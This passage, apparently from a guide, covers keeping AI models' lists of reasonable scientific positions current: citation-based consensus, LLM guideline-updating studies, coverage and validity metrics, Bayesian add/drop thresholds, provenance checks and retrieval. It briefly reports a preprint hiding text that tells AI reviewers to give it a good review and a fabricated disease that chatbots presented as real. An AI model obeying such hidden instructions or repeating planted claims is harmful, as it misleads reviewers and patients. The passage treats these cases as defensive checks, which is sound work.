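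Textbooks and experts' overviews have the worst documented record. In 1992 Antman and colleagues compared three decades of expert advice on heart attacks with what the trials had shown at each point (recounted in Rennie and Chalmers 2009, *Systematic reviews of clinical trials*, James Lind Library). They used cumulative meta-analysis, which adds a drug's trials in order of date and updates the combined result each time to find when it first becomes statistically significant. More than half of the experts began recommending clot-dissolving drugs only 13 years after the pooled trials could have shown that they worked. For antiplatelet drugs, which stop blood cells from clumping, the delay was 10 years.

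These delays depend partly on hindsight. Nobody at the time had added up the trials, and testing the total again after every trial gives chance more opportunities to produce a significant result. But hindsight can't explain why most experts took another six years to recommend antiplatelet drugs after the first meta-analysis was published. The *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* likewise described the benefits of clot-dissolving treatment as unproven five years after a systematic review found that it saved lives.

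In those years, most experts didn't yet give the best-supported answer. A reference range compiled from pooled trials would have included it, but one compiled from textbooks would have left it out.

Surveys can show a change of opinion within weeks, but only if they are run at the right time. The results also depend on who is asked. The 2025 poll on dark energy, for example, might have had different results if it had gone only to cosmologists.

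### Reading consensus from citations

Researchers can use citation records to detect agreement without surveying scientists. Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, assume that rival camps in a dispute mostly cite their own side, and that these divisions shape the citation network less as consensus forms. They tested their method on settled questions, such as whether smoking causes cancer and whether coffee does. They then applied it to whether mobile phones cause cancer and whether vaccines cause autism.

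adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, explain the procedure. The analyst collects the papers on a question, links each to the papers it cites, and has an algorithm divide the network into tightly connected communities. A statistic called modularity measures how well separated these are. In its usual form it is

Q = Σ [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

The sum runs over the communities. L_c is the number of citations between papers in community c, m is the number of citations in the whole network, and d_c is the number of citation links attached to papers in c, counting links inside the community twice. Suppose two equal camps produce 100 citations, with 45 inside each camp and 10 between them. Each camp then has d_c = 100, and Q = 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.4. If 25 citations are inside each camp and 50 are between them, Q falls to zero. When a field reaches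 consensus, its modularity drops to a low level and stays there.

adams and Light applied the method to research on the children of same-sex couples. During a 2013 Supreme Court case, Justice Antonin Scalia had spoken of considerable disagreement among sociologists on the subject. The citation network pointed to a consensus, dating from the early 2000s, that these children fare no differently from others. The authors add that a search by keywords can miss relevant papers or bring in irrelevant ones, and that a consensus may later change.

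A more basic objection came from Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark, who pointed out that the method treats a citation that attacks a paper like one that endorses it. Shwed and Bearman (2012) reply in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* that sorting the two kinds would require expert judgment, which the method was designed to avoid. That is a good defence if the aim is a neutral verdict for a court. It helps a maintainer less, because modularity doesn't show what the positions are, and someone with expertise has to read the papers anyway. Citation patterns are more useful to a maintainer as a warning sign, because a rise in modularity after years at a low level may mean that a settled question is reopening.

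The vaccine case also shows that continued argument in print doesn't always mean a field is divided. Shwed and Bearman describe research on autism and vaccines as "flat" because researchers kept responding to irrelevant criticism from outside. A maintainer who counted papers on the topic could easily mistake that activity for a sign that the question was still open.

A successful replication is stronger evidence for a finding than another citation of it, and a failed one may be the earliest reason to doubt a position. But replication records are not a representative sample, because researchers tend to repeat famous or suspicious studies. If nobody has tried to replicate a claim, the entry should record that separately from a failed replication.

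### Whether a language model can keep the list current

Much of this work is reading, so a model might be able to do it. Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) tested this on the lymphoma guideline in *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*. In August 2025, two months before the new version came out, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini-high the 2021 text and access to web search. They asked both models to find practice-changing evidence published since June 2021 and propose updates.

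The published revision contained 30 substantive changes. With half marks for partial matches, o4-mini-high predicted 40% of them and Gemini 36.7%. A third clinician, who didn't know which model had written what, gave scores less than two points lower. The models did best on changes to disease classification and missed all four changes to radiotherapy. o4-mini-high found three of the 26 new publications the committee cited, and Gemini found one.

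The direction of the errors matters most for a reference range. Both models overstated evidence. They predicted that a newer drug combination would replace the older one, but the committee kept both as options. They also presented drugs approved in the United States or Japan as the current standard for a German guideline. A maintainer who accepted these drafts would have removed positions the field still held and added positions from other countries.

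The same models were much better at smaller tasks. When Knauer and colleagues named a well-known study and asked for ten facts about it, such as the number of participants and the main result, o4-mini-high scored 99.2% across 80 studies. Working in sequence, the two models also checked 28 recently updated guidelines and found errors that the human editors had missed, including a treatment described as off-label although regulators had recently approved it. Checking the models' flags took a person 10 to 15 minutes per guideline. Nobody searched the guidelines for errors the models had missed, so the share of errors the models caught is unknown.

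The test covered only one guideline and required the models to predict four years of changes at once. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, which would probably score higher. Some predictions counted as wrong may have been good ideas that the committee overlooked. For now, the results support using models to extract facts and flag possible changes while people decide which positions belong on the list.

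### Comparing a model with the reference range

Once the list exists, two fractions describe how well a model's answer matches it. Let M be the set of positions in the answer and R_t the reference range at date t:

coverage = |M ∩ R_t| / |R_t|
validity = |M ∩ R_t| / |M|

The bars mean "the number of positions in", and M ∩ R_t is the set of positions in both. Coverage is the share of the field's positions that the model mentions. Validity is the share of the model's positions that the field holds. Both are necessary because a model can get perfect coverage by listing every position anyone has proposed, and perfect validity by naming one position that the field clearly holds.

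Here is an invented example about a drug:

| Position | Field in 2021 | Field in 2026 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to all patients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give it only to high-risk patients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It is too early to say | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give it only with a second drug | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give it only by injection | Yes | No | No |
| Give it at half the dose | No | Yes | No |
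| Do not give it | No | Yes | No |

The field holds five positions in 2026. The model's list has four, three of which are on the field's list, so coverage is 3/5 and validity is 3/4. The model's list fits the field's 2021 list better, with coverage of 4/5 and validity of 4/4.

Only the last four rows give information about the model's age, because the other positions appear in both years. The model matches 2021 on three of the four. The strongest sign is the second-drug rule, which the model still recommends after the field has dropped it. A missing position is more ambiguous, since the model may have omitted it to keep the answer short. Asking "Are there any other positions that researchers currently take seriously?" helps to distinguish such an omission from a gap in the model's knowledge. One question with four informative rows is far too little to date a model, so the comparison needs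 to cover many questions from the same field.

Coverage can also be weighted by support. In the 2025 dark energy poll, the two leading explanations received 49.9 of the 75.8 percentage points that went to the four named explanations. An answer that mentioned only those two would have a coverage of 2/4, but a weighted coverage of 0.66. Weighting penalizes short answers less, but it would also have penalized an assistant in 1997 less for ignoring dark energy, so it is safer to report both figures.

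Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured coverage on a large scale in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, uses 60 questions about values and politics, such as whether the government should tighten gun control. They recruited 1,208 people who matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three questions in their own words, voted on other participants' statements, and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their view. An algorithm grouped people who voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group's average rating of its answer was at least 4.

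The eight models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41, with DeepSeek V3 scoring highest. An answer that satisfied exactly one group per question would have scored 0.169. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any model covered it raised the score to 0.687, so the models partly miss different viewpoints. When the researchers weighted groups by size, seven of the eight models scored below 0.524, the score for an answer that satisfied only the largest group.

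These scores may make the models look narrower than they are. A person can find their position in an answer and still give it a 3 because the wording seems lukewarm. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups vary more, which would make the threshold harder to reach. The groups are also rough. Each of the 1,208 people answered three questions, which comes to about 60 people per question, so a viewpoint with 5% support rests on about three people. The benchmark also doesn't measure validity.

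### Why a public sample cannot stand in for a field

Poole-Dayan and colleagues chose most of their questions so that people could answer them without specialist knowledge. That makes sense for questions about values, where the goal is to represent the public's views. But public views are a poor reference for the range of reasonable scientific positions. Few members of the public could volunteer the half-dose position in the drug example, so it would be missing from the reference and a model could omit it without losing coverage. If a sizeable group believed that vaccines cause autism, as might happen, a model would gain coverage by presenting that belief as reasonable.

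Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a claim of pluralism means little unless it specifies whose judgments define success. They reviewed work available up to October 2026 and found four studies of Overton pluralism that met their criteria. All four used an undivided population as the reference and reported no separate results by country or subgroup.

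OvertonBench's method could still work with specialists as the sample instead. They could write their positions on a technical question, vote on each other's statements, and use the votes to identify which positions are really distinct. Unlike a multiple-choice poll, this doesn't require the organiser to know all the positions in advance.

AI alignment is a young field with no equivalent of Cochrane's systematic reviews in medicine, and it is hard to decide who belongs to it. Authors at machine learning conferences, safety staff at AI companies and independent researchers who publish on web forums may hold quite different ranges of positions. Pooling them would let the largest group dominate, so it would be better to record each group's range separately and note where they differ.

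### When researchers write with the same assistants

A reference range can expose an outdated model only if the model didn't help produce it. Suppose many researchers draft their papers with the same assistant, and it favours one position. More papers then repeat that position, and a maintainer who counts papers sees a growing consensus. Developers train the next model on those papers, and it favours the position more strongly. The model and the reference range now agree, although no new evidence has come in.

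*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a loop of this kind. A group of people and one assistant try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each person makes a noisy measurement of it in every round. The assistant combines people's beliefs, giving each a weight λ₁, and people give the assistant's estimate a weight λ₂ when they update their own. A weight of 1 means trusting the other party as much as oneself. People treat the assistant as an independent source, although its estimate already contains their own earlier beliefs, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

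With N − 1 people and one assistant, a belief that travels from the people to the assistant and back has its weight multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is 1 or less, everyone's estimate converges on the truth. If it is more than 1, the probability that everyone's estimate converges on the truth is zero. New measurements can't correct this, because their total weight grows steadily while the weight of the recycled beliefs grows exponentially. For 100 people, the product exceeds 1 whenever λ₁ and λ₂ are both above 0.1.

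How easily lock-in occurs depends on how the assistant combines beliefs. In the model, the assistant's confidence grows with the number of people it listens to, as if each had independent evidence. If it only averaged their beliefs, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the assistant more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each voice less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking pulls the other way. The open question for science is therefore whether researchers treat an assistant's summary as extra evidence or as a report of evidence they already have.

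Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people and the authority they consulted. Opinions converged near one end of the scale on all four topics, which were taken from a Reddit debating forum. The simulated people had instructions to trust the authority and received no new evidence, so the result mainly illustrates the effect of deference.

Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed WildChat, which contains 837,989 ChatGPT conversations collected over a year, and measured the variety of ideas in what users wrote about morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a new model version. But over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to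 a loss of variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. They call this early evidence and say the effect still needs study in science, where authors and reviewers may use the same models.

Findings on the models' own output are more encouraging. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts for each. They broke the answers into 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated

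D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims in group i. D measures the effective number of different claims. Two claims made equally often give D = 2, but if one accounts for 90% of the total, D is only 1.4.

Diversity rose between successive versions in three of the four model families, which is evidence against a steady narrowing. But every model was less diverse than the top 40 Google results for the same topic. The most diverse model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, while the search results scored at least 3,110. Letting models retrieve web pages raised their diversity, especially for countries whose search results were diverse. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

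A high D doesn't guarantee good coverage, because a model that makes many different mistakes also scores high. Such mistakes might partly explain why small models do well. The study used general topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, so it doesn't show how models handle open scientific questions. It does suggest that a maintainer should search widely before asking a model for a list of positions. On country-specific topics, the models' claims matched English Wikipedia more than the local-language version in five of eight cases, so the search should include any other languages in which the field publishes.

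Several habits help to keep a reference range independent:

- Count sources of evidence instead of papers. Ten articles that repeat one trial add one trial to the entry.
- Give original data and replications more weight than commentary, which an assistant can produce in any quantity.
- Collect experts' positions before they see the assistant's answer, and ask whether they used an assistant to write theirs.
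- Never let the model under test decide which positions go on the list. If another model extracts facts, have a person compare a sample with the original papers.
- Keep a version based on literature from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If a position has gained many supporters since then but no new evidence, look into where the support came from.

Wright and colleagues also recommend that developers limit the amount of AI-written text in the documents a model searches, because the model may otherwise retrieve opinions from its own earlier output.

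## Deciding when to add, drop or reweight a position

Whenever a relevant study appears, the maintainer of a reference range has to decide whether it changes an entry. It helps to have a rule fixed in advance, because a maintainer without one will probably add positions that have been in the news and keep any that nobody has complained about. One workable rule is to give each position a probability, revise the probabilities after each study, and compare them with two thresholds, one for entering the range and a lower one for leaving it.

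### Updating the probabilities

Bayesian updating is the standard method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The maintainer starts with a probability for each position H, called the prior and written P(H). When a study reports a result E, the maintainer estimates how probable that result would be if each position were true. This is the position's likelihood, P(E | H). The revised probability is

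P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / Σ P(E | Hⱼ) P(Hⱼ)

The sum runs over all the positions, and dividing by it makes the revised probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, a question has three possible answers, A, B and C, with starting probabilities of 0.80, 0.17 and 0.03. A position enters the range when its probability reaches 0.05 and leaves when it falls below 0.02, so the range starts with A and B. The first study then reports a result with a likelihood of 0.1 under A and 0.4 under B and C. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.080, 0.068 and 0.012, which add up to 0.160. Dividing each product by 0.160 gives updated probabilities of 0.50, 0.425 and 0.075, so C enters the range.

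Study two has likelihoods of 0.05 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.05 for C. It lowers C's weight below 0.02, so the AI drops C from its range. A third study with the same likelihoods determines what happens to A.

| Stage | A | B | C | Positions in the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 | A, B |
| After study one | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.075 | A, B, C |
| After study two | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.016 | A, B |
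| After study three, if it is independent | 0.012 | 0.987 | 0.002 | B |
| After study three, if it shares data with study two | 0.036 | 0.959 | 0.005 | A, B |

The last row counts study three at half strength by raising its likelihoods to the power ½. A fully independent study gets the power 1. If study three had merely reanalysed all of study two's data, it would add almost nothing, and the maintainer could use the power 0, which turns every likelihood into 1. The power ½ is a rough compromise for a partial overlap. It replaces each likelihood with its square root, so 0.05 becomes about 0.224 and 0.5 becomes about 0.707. The result now favours B over A by about 3 to 1 instead of 10 to 1, which isn't enough to remove A.

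C entered the range briefly, and only because study one's result counted against A. That result fitted C no better than it fitted B. A maintainer who looks only for papers that argue for a new position would miss entries like this.

The most important effect of study one was to change the weights of positions A and B. Both stayed in the range, but A went from almost five times as probable as B to barely ahead of it. An assistant that still called A the standard view would be out of date even if it listed every position in the range. A simple rule is to rewrite the stated weights whenever a position's odds, p/(1 − p), have at least doubled or halved since the last wording. Study one met this condition because A's odds fell by a factor of four, from 4 to 1.

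When only B is left, the assistant should say that the evidence strongly favours B. A probability of 0.987 is not a proof.

### Why the thresholds should differ

Suppose there were a single threshold of 0.05 for adding and dropping positions, and C had a probability of 0.045. A small study whose result is 1.3 times as probable if C is true as if it is false would raise C to 0.058. An equally strong study in the other direction would return it to 0.045. Minor papers would keep moving C in and out of the range, and users who asked in different months would get different lists for no good reason.

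With an exit threshold of 0.02, C enters once and stays. To fall from 0.05 to 0.02, a position needs evidence that is about 2.6 times as probable if the position is wrong as if it is right. Engineers call a gap between entry and exit thresholds hysteresis. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 uses one to avoid switching repeatedly.

The level of the thresholds should depend on what mistakes cost. Let c be the cost of listing a position that turns out to be wrong, and L the cost of leaving out one that turns out to be right. Listing a position with probability p is worthwhile when pL > (1 − p)c, or

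p > c/(c + L)

A threshold of 0.05 therefore implies that omitting the right answer is 19 times as bad as listing a wrong one, and 0.02 implies 49 times. These ratios are plausible for someone planning experiments, but they would be much too high for a patient choosing between treatments, who could be harmed by acting on a position with a 5% chance of being right. The two thresholds differ because each change to the list takes work to check and can confuse users.

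A drawback of hysteresis is that two maintainers who began in different years could publish different ranges from the same evidence. In the example, C started outside the range at 0.03, while A ended inside it at 0.036. If maintainers marked every position between 0.02 and 0.05 as marginal and printed its probability, readers could see the discrepancy.

### Where the numbers would come from

Likelihoods are easiest to defend when each position predicts a number. Say that A predicts that a drug lowers the death rate by 4 percentage points, B predicts no effect, and a trial finds a reduction of 1 point with a standard error of 1.5. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each likelihood is proportional to

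exp(−(x − μ)²/2s²)

where x is the observed effect, μ the predicted one and s the standard error. This gives 0.14 for A and 0.80 for B, a ratio of nearly 6 to 1 in favour of B. Only the ratio matters, so the maintainer can ignore the constant in front.

Priors are harder to estimate, and opinion surveys can't supply them directly. A better source is a group of specialists who each give probabilities before they see the new study. A maintainer can also use the record of similar claims, such as how often early positive results for a type of drug held up in large trials.

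No position on the list should start at zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. The list also needs an entry for "something else". If the likelihoods in study one had been 0.001, 0.004 and 0.004, the revised probabilities would have been the same, although such a surprising result might mean that A, B and C are all wrong. It might also mean nothing, since a sufficiently detailed result is improbable on any theory. Nobody can calculate a likelihood for an unknown answer, so when a result surprises the supporters of every listed position, the maintainer should search for a missing one.

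The calculation so far also assumes that each study is sound. Suppose there is a 20% chance that study three has a serious flaw, and that a flawed study would produce the same result with probability 0.3 whichever position is true. The likelihood for A becomes 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10, and the likelihood for B becomes 0.46. A then finishes at 0.025 and stays in the range, even if study three is independent.

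Other modest changes would also keep A in the range. If A had started at 0.90, with B and C at half their original values, it would have finished at 0.026. If the studies share data, A drops out only when the maintainer sets the power for study three above about 0.76. The rule could sensibly require the maintainer to repeat the calculation with several defensible sets of numbers and drop a position only if it falls out of the range under all of them. A would then stay in the range as a marginal position until another independent study is available.

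### When nobody can defend a likelihood

Many scientific positions are stated too loosely to predict a number. For these, the maintainer can ask several specialists, separately, how many times more probable a study's result would be under one position than under another. If their answers all lead to the same decision, the exact figure doesn't matter. If they disagree about which position the study favours, the maintainer should leave the weights unchanged and note the disagreement, because invented likelihoods would make a guess look like a calculation.

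Medicine and climate science have systems for grading evidence in words. GRADE, which Cochrane reviewers use, rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the grade for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates or signs that negative studies went unpublished. They can raise it for a very large effect or one that grows with the dose.

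The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) asks its authors to rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts and studies as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into a level of confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high. Where they can quantify the uncertainty, they also use fixed terms for probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very unlikely" means at most 10%, and "extremely unlikely" means at most 5%, the same figure as the entry threshold in the example.

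For a range of positions, the main difference is that the IPCC system rates agreement on its own scale, so a maintainer can see whether a position rests on data or mostly on how many people support it. GRADE is more explicit about how to reach a grade, which makes it easier for two people to check each other's work. But a GRADE label describes confidence in an estimated effect, not the probability that a position is true. "Low certainty" that a treatment works is a reason to list "it is too early to say" beside "it works", but listing "it does not work" requires evidence that it doesn't.

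Graded labels can also have two thresholds. A maintainer might add a position once there is low-certainty evidence for it from traceable data, and drop it only when the evidence against it reaches at least moderate certainty and stays there at the next review. A change of one grade would then rarely be enough to get a position added and soon dropped again.

### Standards for different kinds of evidence

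| New evidence | What it can do to the range | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Close the question at once | That the formal statement matches the question people ask |
| Experiment repeated by an independent team | Bring a position in at full weight, or push another out | Whether the teams share data, samples or software |
| Single preprint | Bring a position in provisionally | Who wrote it, and whether the data exist |
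| Retraction | Cancel the weight that the study had | The reason given, and which later papers relied on it |

A computer-checked proof needs no waiting period. The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs slightly from the conjecture it is supposed to represent, and specialists can usually settle that by reading the definitions. Having other people repeat an experiment guards against mistakes that no statistical calculation on the original data would reveal. A preprint, meaning a paper posted before peer review, lacks both safeguards. It may be right, but it shouldn't be enough to remove a position by itself.

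OpenAI's release of AI-written mathematics shows why provisional entry is useful. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Retraction Watch's collection of reports, *‘Give this paper a good review’*, adds that OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts to repair proofs, correct statements and make other changes. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, was not surprised that one error had spread to three papers and expects people to find more.

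Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, and counting the revised manuscripts brings the total to 2.4%. A maintainer who waited for journals to accept the papers would leave many correct results out of the range for months or years. But one who declared every problem solved on 6 October would have been wrong about the status of at least three manuscripts by the next day. The early count will probably rise, because readers tend to find the easiest errors first.

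The number of attempts is another reason for caution. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If 1% of those attempts had produced a wrong proof that looked right, there would be about 40 such proofs. A proof checker would catch such errors, so manuscripts with a computer-checked version can skip the provisional stage.

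A provisional entry would record that a proof exists, its date, who has checked it so far and when to review it again. It should also list the results the proof depends on. With that list, a maintainer could have traced the single sign error to all three affected manuscripts. The old entry has to stay on file too, because withdrawing a proof returns the question to its earlier state rather than making the theorem false. A provisional entry may have to be removed overnight, so it belongs in a document the assistant reads rather than in the model's weights.

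Retractions of experiments work similarly. In the invented example, suppose that study three was independent and A had left the range at 0.012. If study two's authors then retract it, the maintainer removes its likelihoods from the calculation. With only studies one and three left, A's probability goes back to 0.10 and A re-enters the range. The maintainer can do this only if they have kept each study's likelihoods, not just the latest probabilities.

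The reason for a retraction also matters. Retraction Watch describes a psychology journal that retracted a survey of 1,923 adults because its author refused to share the data. Without the data, nobody can tell whether the findings hold, so the study's weight should fall to zero. The journal *Science* issued only an expression of concern about a 2024 study in which conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average. The authors had found inconsistencies in their dataset, but they say that a reanalysis supports the findings. Marking such an entry and reducing its weight makes more sense than deleting it.

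By the time a paper is retracted, other papers may have repeated its claim many times. A May 2025 paper that reported "large positive" effects of ChatGPT on students' learning had hundreds of citations before its publisher retracted it, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. A maintainer therefore has to look for entries that cite the retracted paper or depend on it indirectly. Leaving this to the assistant is risky. In a test described in the AI Incident Database, Weikuan Gu's team asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

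### Checking where a claim comes from

All of these standards assume that the study took place. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested what happens when it didn't. She invented bixonimania, an eye condition with pink eyelids and a supposed link to blue light from screens. According to The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026), her team posted blog entries about it in March 2024 and two preprints in late April and early May.

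In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes the clues that the paper was fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the Lying Loser", and his university is in a city that doesn't exist. According to the methods section, the whole paper is made up, including its 50 patients. The acknowledgements include thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

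Chatbots nevertheless presented bixonimania as a real diagnosis. When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms, they first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out other causes and mentioned long hours at a screen. In the terms used here, the condition had entered the models' range as a minority position.

*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal that later retracted their paper. From using the models, Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation made them more likely to treat the condition as real, but she gives no counts from before and after. The danger for a human maintainer is clearer, because blog posts, two preprints and a journal article look like several sources of different kinds, though all of them go back to one invention.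 They are an extreme case of studies that share data, and together they should count as one source that contains no evidence.

Checks on provenance, meaning where a claim originally came from, would have caught the hoax in minutes:

- Trace the claim to its earliest source.
- Confirm that the authors and their institution exist, and read the methods section.
- Open the references. An audit of nearly 2.5 million papers by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, which Retraction Watch summarises, found that one in 277 papers from early 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023.
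- Look for hidden text if a model helps to grade papers. Nick Brown, who investigates suspect research, found a sentence in one preprint telling AI reviewers to give it a good review. The authors had set it in tiny type in the same colour as the graph behind it.
- Search for retraction notices on every version of the paper, because a notice on the journal version may not reach the preprint.

A careful forger could pass several of these checks. Osmanovic Thunström made the papers absurd on purpose, so the experiment shows that obvious fakes can get through but gives little evidence of how often subtle ones do. Requiring another team to repeat an experiment before other positions are dropped because of it offers some protection against subtle fakes.

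### What developers' written rules require

In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks its AI model Claude to hold beliefs with as much confidence as the evidence supports, even when this conflicts with the position of an official scientific body. Claude may also disagree with experts when it has good reason to. Under these principles, a guideline is strong but not conclusive evidence about the range of reasonable positions. That seems right, since textbooks called some heart-attack drugs unproven for years after trials had shown their benefit.

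On political and social topics, Anthropic asks Claude to try to represent several perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", while staying factually accurate. Because the principle covers empirical disagreement, it is easy to extend to open scientific questions. On settled questions, Anthropic permits Claude to say plainly that a claim is false. It also calls deliberately vague answers that avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice" and considers them a breach of honesty, so an assistant that listed a discredited position just to avoid an argument would be breaking that rule.

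Businesses that build on Claude can turn off its default of giving balanced perspectives, for example so that students can practise one-sided debate. An auditor who finds a suspiciously narrow range of positions should therefore check the assistant's instructions before attributing it to the model.

OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains how the company reorganised it around five values on 29 October 2026. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another, human agency, covers people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. An assistant that presented a contested question as settled would fall short of both values.

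The 2025 version was more specific about disputes. It had a section headed "Assume an objective point of view" (discussed in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*), and OpenAI said the aim was to default to objectivity and not steer users with an agenda. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the old and new texts "philosophically and practically similar", so the default towards objectivity probably still applies. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach the model little about difficult cases. For a range of positions, the difficult cases are those close to the thresholds.

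These principles leave open how much agreement amounts to a consensus and who has to agree, so a maintainer who follows both companies' rules still has to choose thresholds.

### How quickly to narrow

Adding a position too early usually does little harm, since users can see that it has little support. They are less likely to notice when a position is dropped too early, because they don't know what is missing from an answer.

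Minority views sometimes win, which is a reason to narrow the range slowly. It is a weaker reason than it seems, because people remember the minority views that succeeded and forget the much larger number that failed. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, then accepted that continents move in the 1960s, when evidence from the sea floor came in. A maintainer with strict thresholds might have removed the idea in the 1930s. Such cases show that a comeback is possible, which a low exit threshold already allows for.

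A stronger argument is that many people use the same assistant. When a textbook omits a position, students can still meet it in other books. If most researchers in a field consult one assistant and it stops mentioning position C, fewer of them will think of testing C. After study two in the example, C stood at 0.016, and a single study favouring it by a little over 3 to 1 would bring it back into the range, but only if somebody ran that study. The formula doesn't account for evidence that nobody collected because nobody had heard of the idea, so dropping a position may be permanent even though the formula allows it to return. Anthropic raises a related concern in Claude's constitution, noting that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could have an outsized effect, and warning against a "homogenization of views".

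The argument for narrowing the range promptly is that people use the answer in the meantime. False balance, which Sorensen and colleagues warned about, misleads them even when every position on the list was once reasonable. A patient may choose a treatment that trials have shown to be useless, and a research group may spend a year building on a result that others could not reproduce. Labeling each position with its level of support helps only if people read the labels, and a short answer often has no room for them. Slow narrowing can also become an excuse for never removing anything, since almost any position has a few defenders left.

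Whether revising too late is worse than revising too soon depends mostly on what the answer is for. Someone who has to act now needs the positions that the evidence currently supports. A researcher choosing what to test can also use an unlikely position, provided its weight is clear. It therefore makes sense to keep two lists, a short one for ordinary answers and a longer one for research questions. A position whose weight falls below 0.02 under every defensible set of numbers would leave the short list immediately. It would remain on the longer list until it had stayed below the threshold at two successive reviews, with a note of the evidence that removed it from the short list and the kind of result that would bring it back.

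The assistant should remove invented claims like bixonimania from both lists at once, along with any conjecture that a checked proof has refuted. If acting on a discarded position could injure someone, the assistant should mention that position only together with the evidence against it.

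## Supplying new literature when a question is asked

With retrieval, a new review can affect an assistant's answers within minutes of somebody adding it to the collection. But an old review that nobody has removed or marked as outdated also keeps affecting answers, and it can even override a newer view the model already had.

### How an old view survives each step

An assistant with retrieval usually works like this:

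1. The model decides whether to search or to answer from its weights.
2. If it searches, it writes a query.
3. A search program finds documents that resemble the query. It typically turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when the texts are about the same thing.
4. A second program, the re-ranker, may reorder the best matches. The top few go into the model's input.
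5. The model reads them and either answers or searches again.

A model can keep an old view because it never searches for new literature. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models 200 questions with widely known answers and 200 about news from November 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and on 1% of the others. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, but answered 38 of those 39 correctly.

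The wording of the question affected whether the models searched. Over half of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". Pathirage and Srijomkwan score each model from −1 to 1, giving credit when it searches and then answers correctly and penalizing it when it fails to search. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored 0.83 to 0.85 on questions with a cue and 0.57 to 0.58 on those without.

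Deciding to search is also easy for questions about last week's news, because the model has no answer to give. The model may not search when asked "Do probiotics prevent severe necrotising enterocolitis?", because the question has no time cue, looks like a textbook question, and is one to which the model can give an old answer. The benchmark didn't include questions of this kind. An operator can avoid the problem by requiring a search for every question on a topic in the reference range.

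*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) finds that search makes models more accurate on questions that have an answer but worse at declining to answer those that don't. A model that always searches could therefore stop treating "it is too early to tell" as a reasonable position on an open scientific question. Models declined much more reliably when the search results included evidence that the question had no answer, so the collection it searches should include reviews that found the evidence insufficient.

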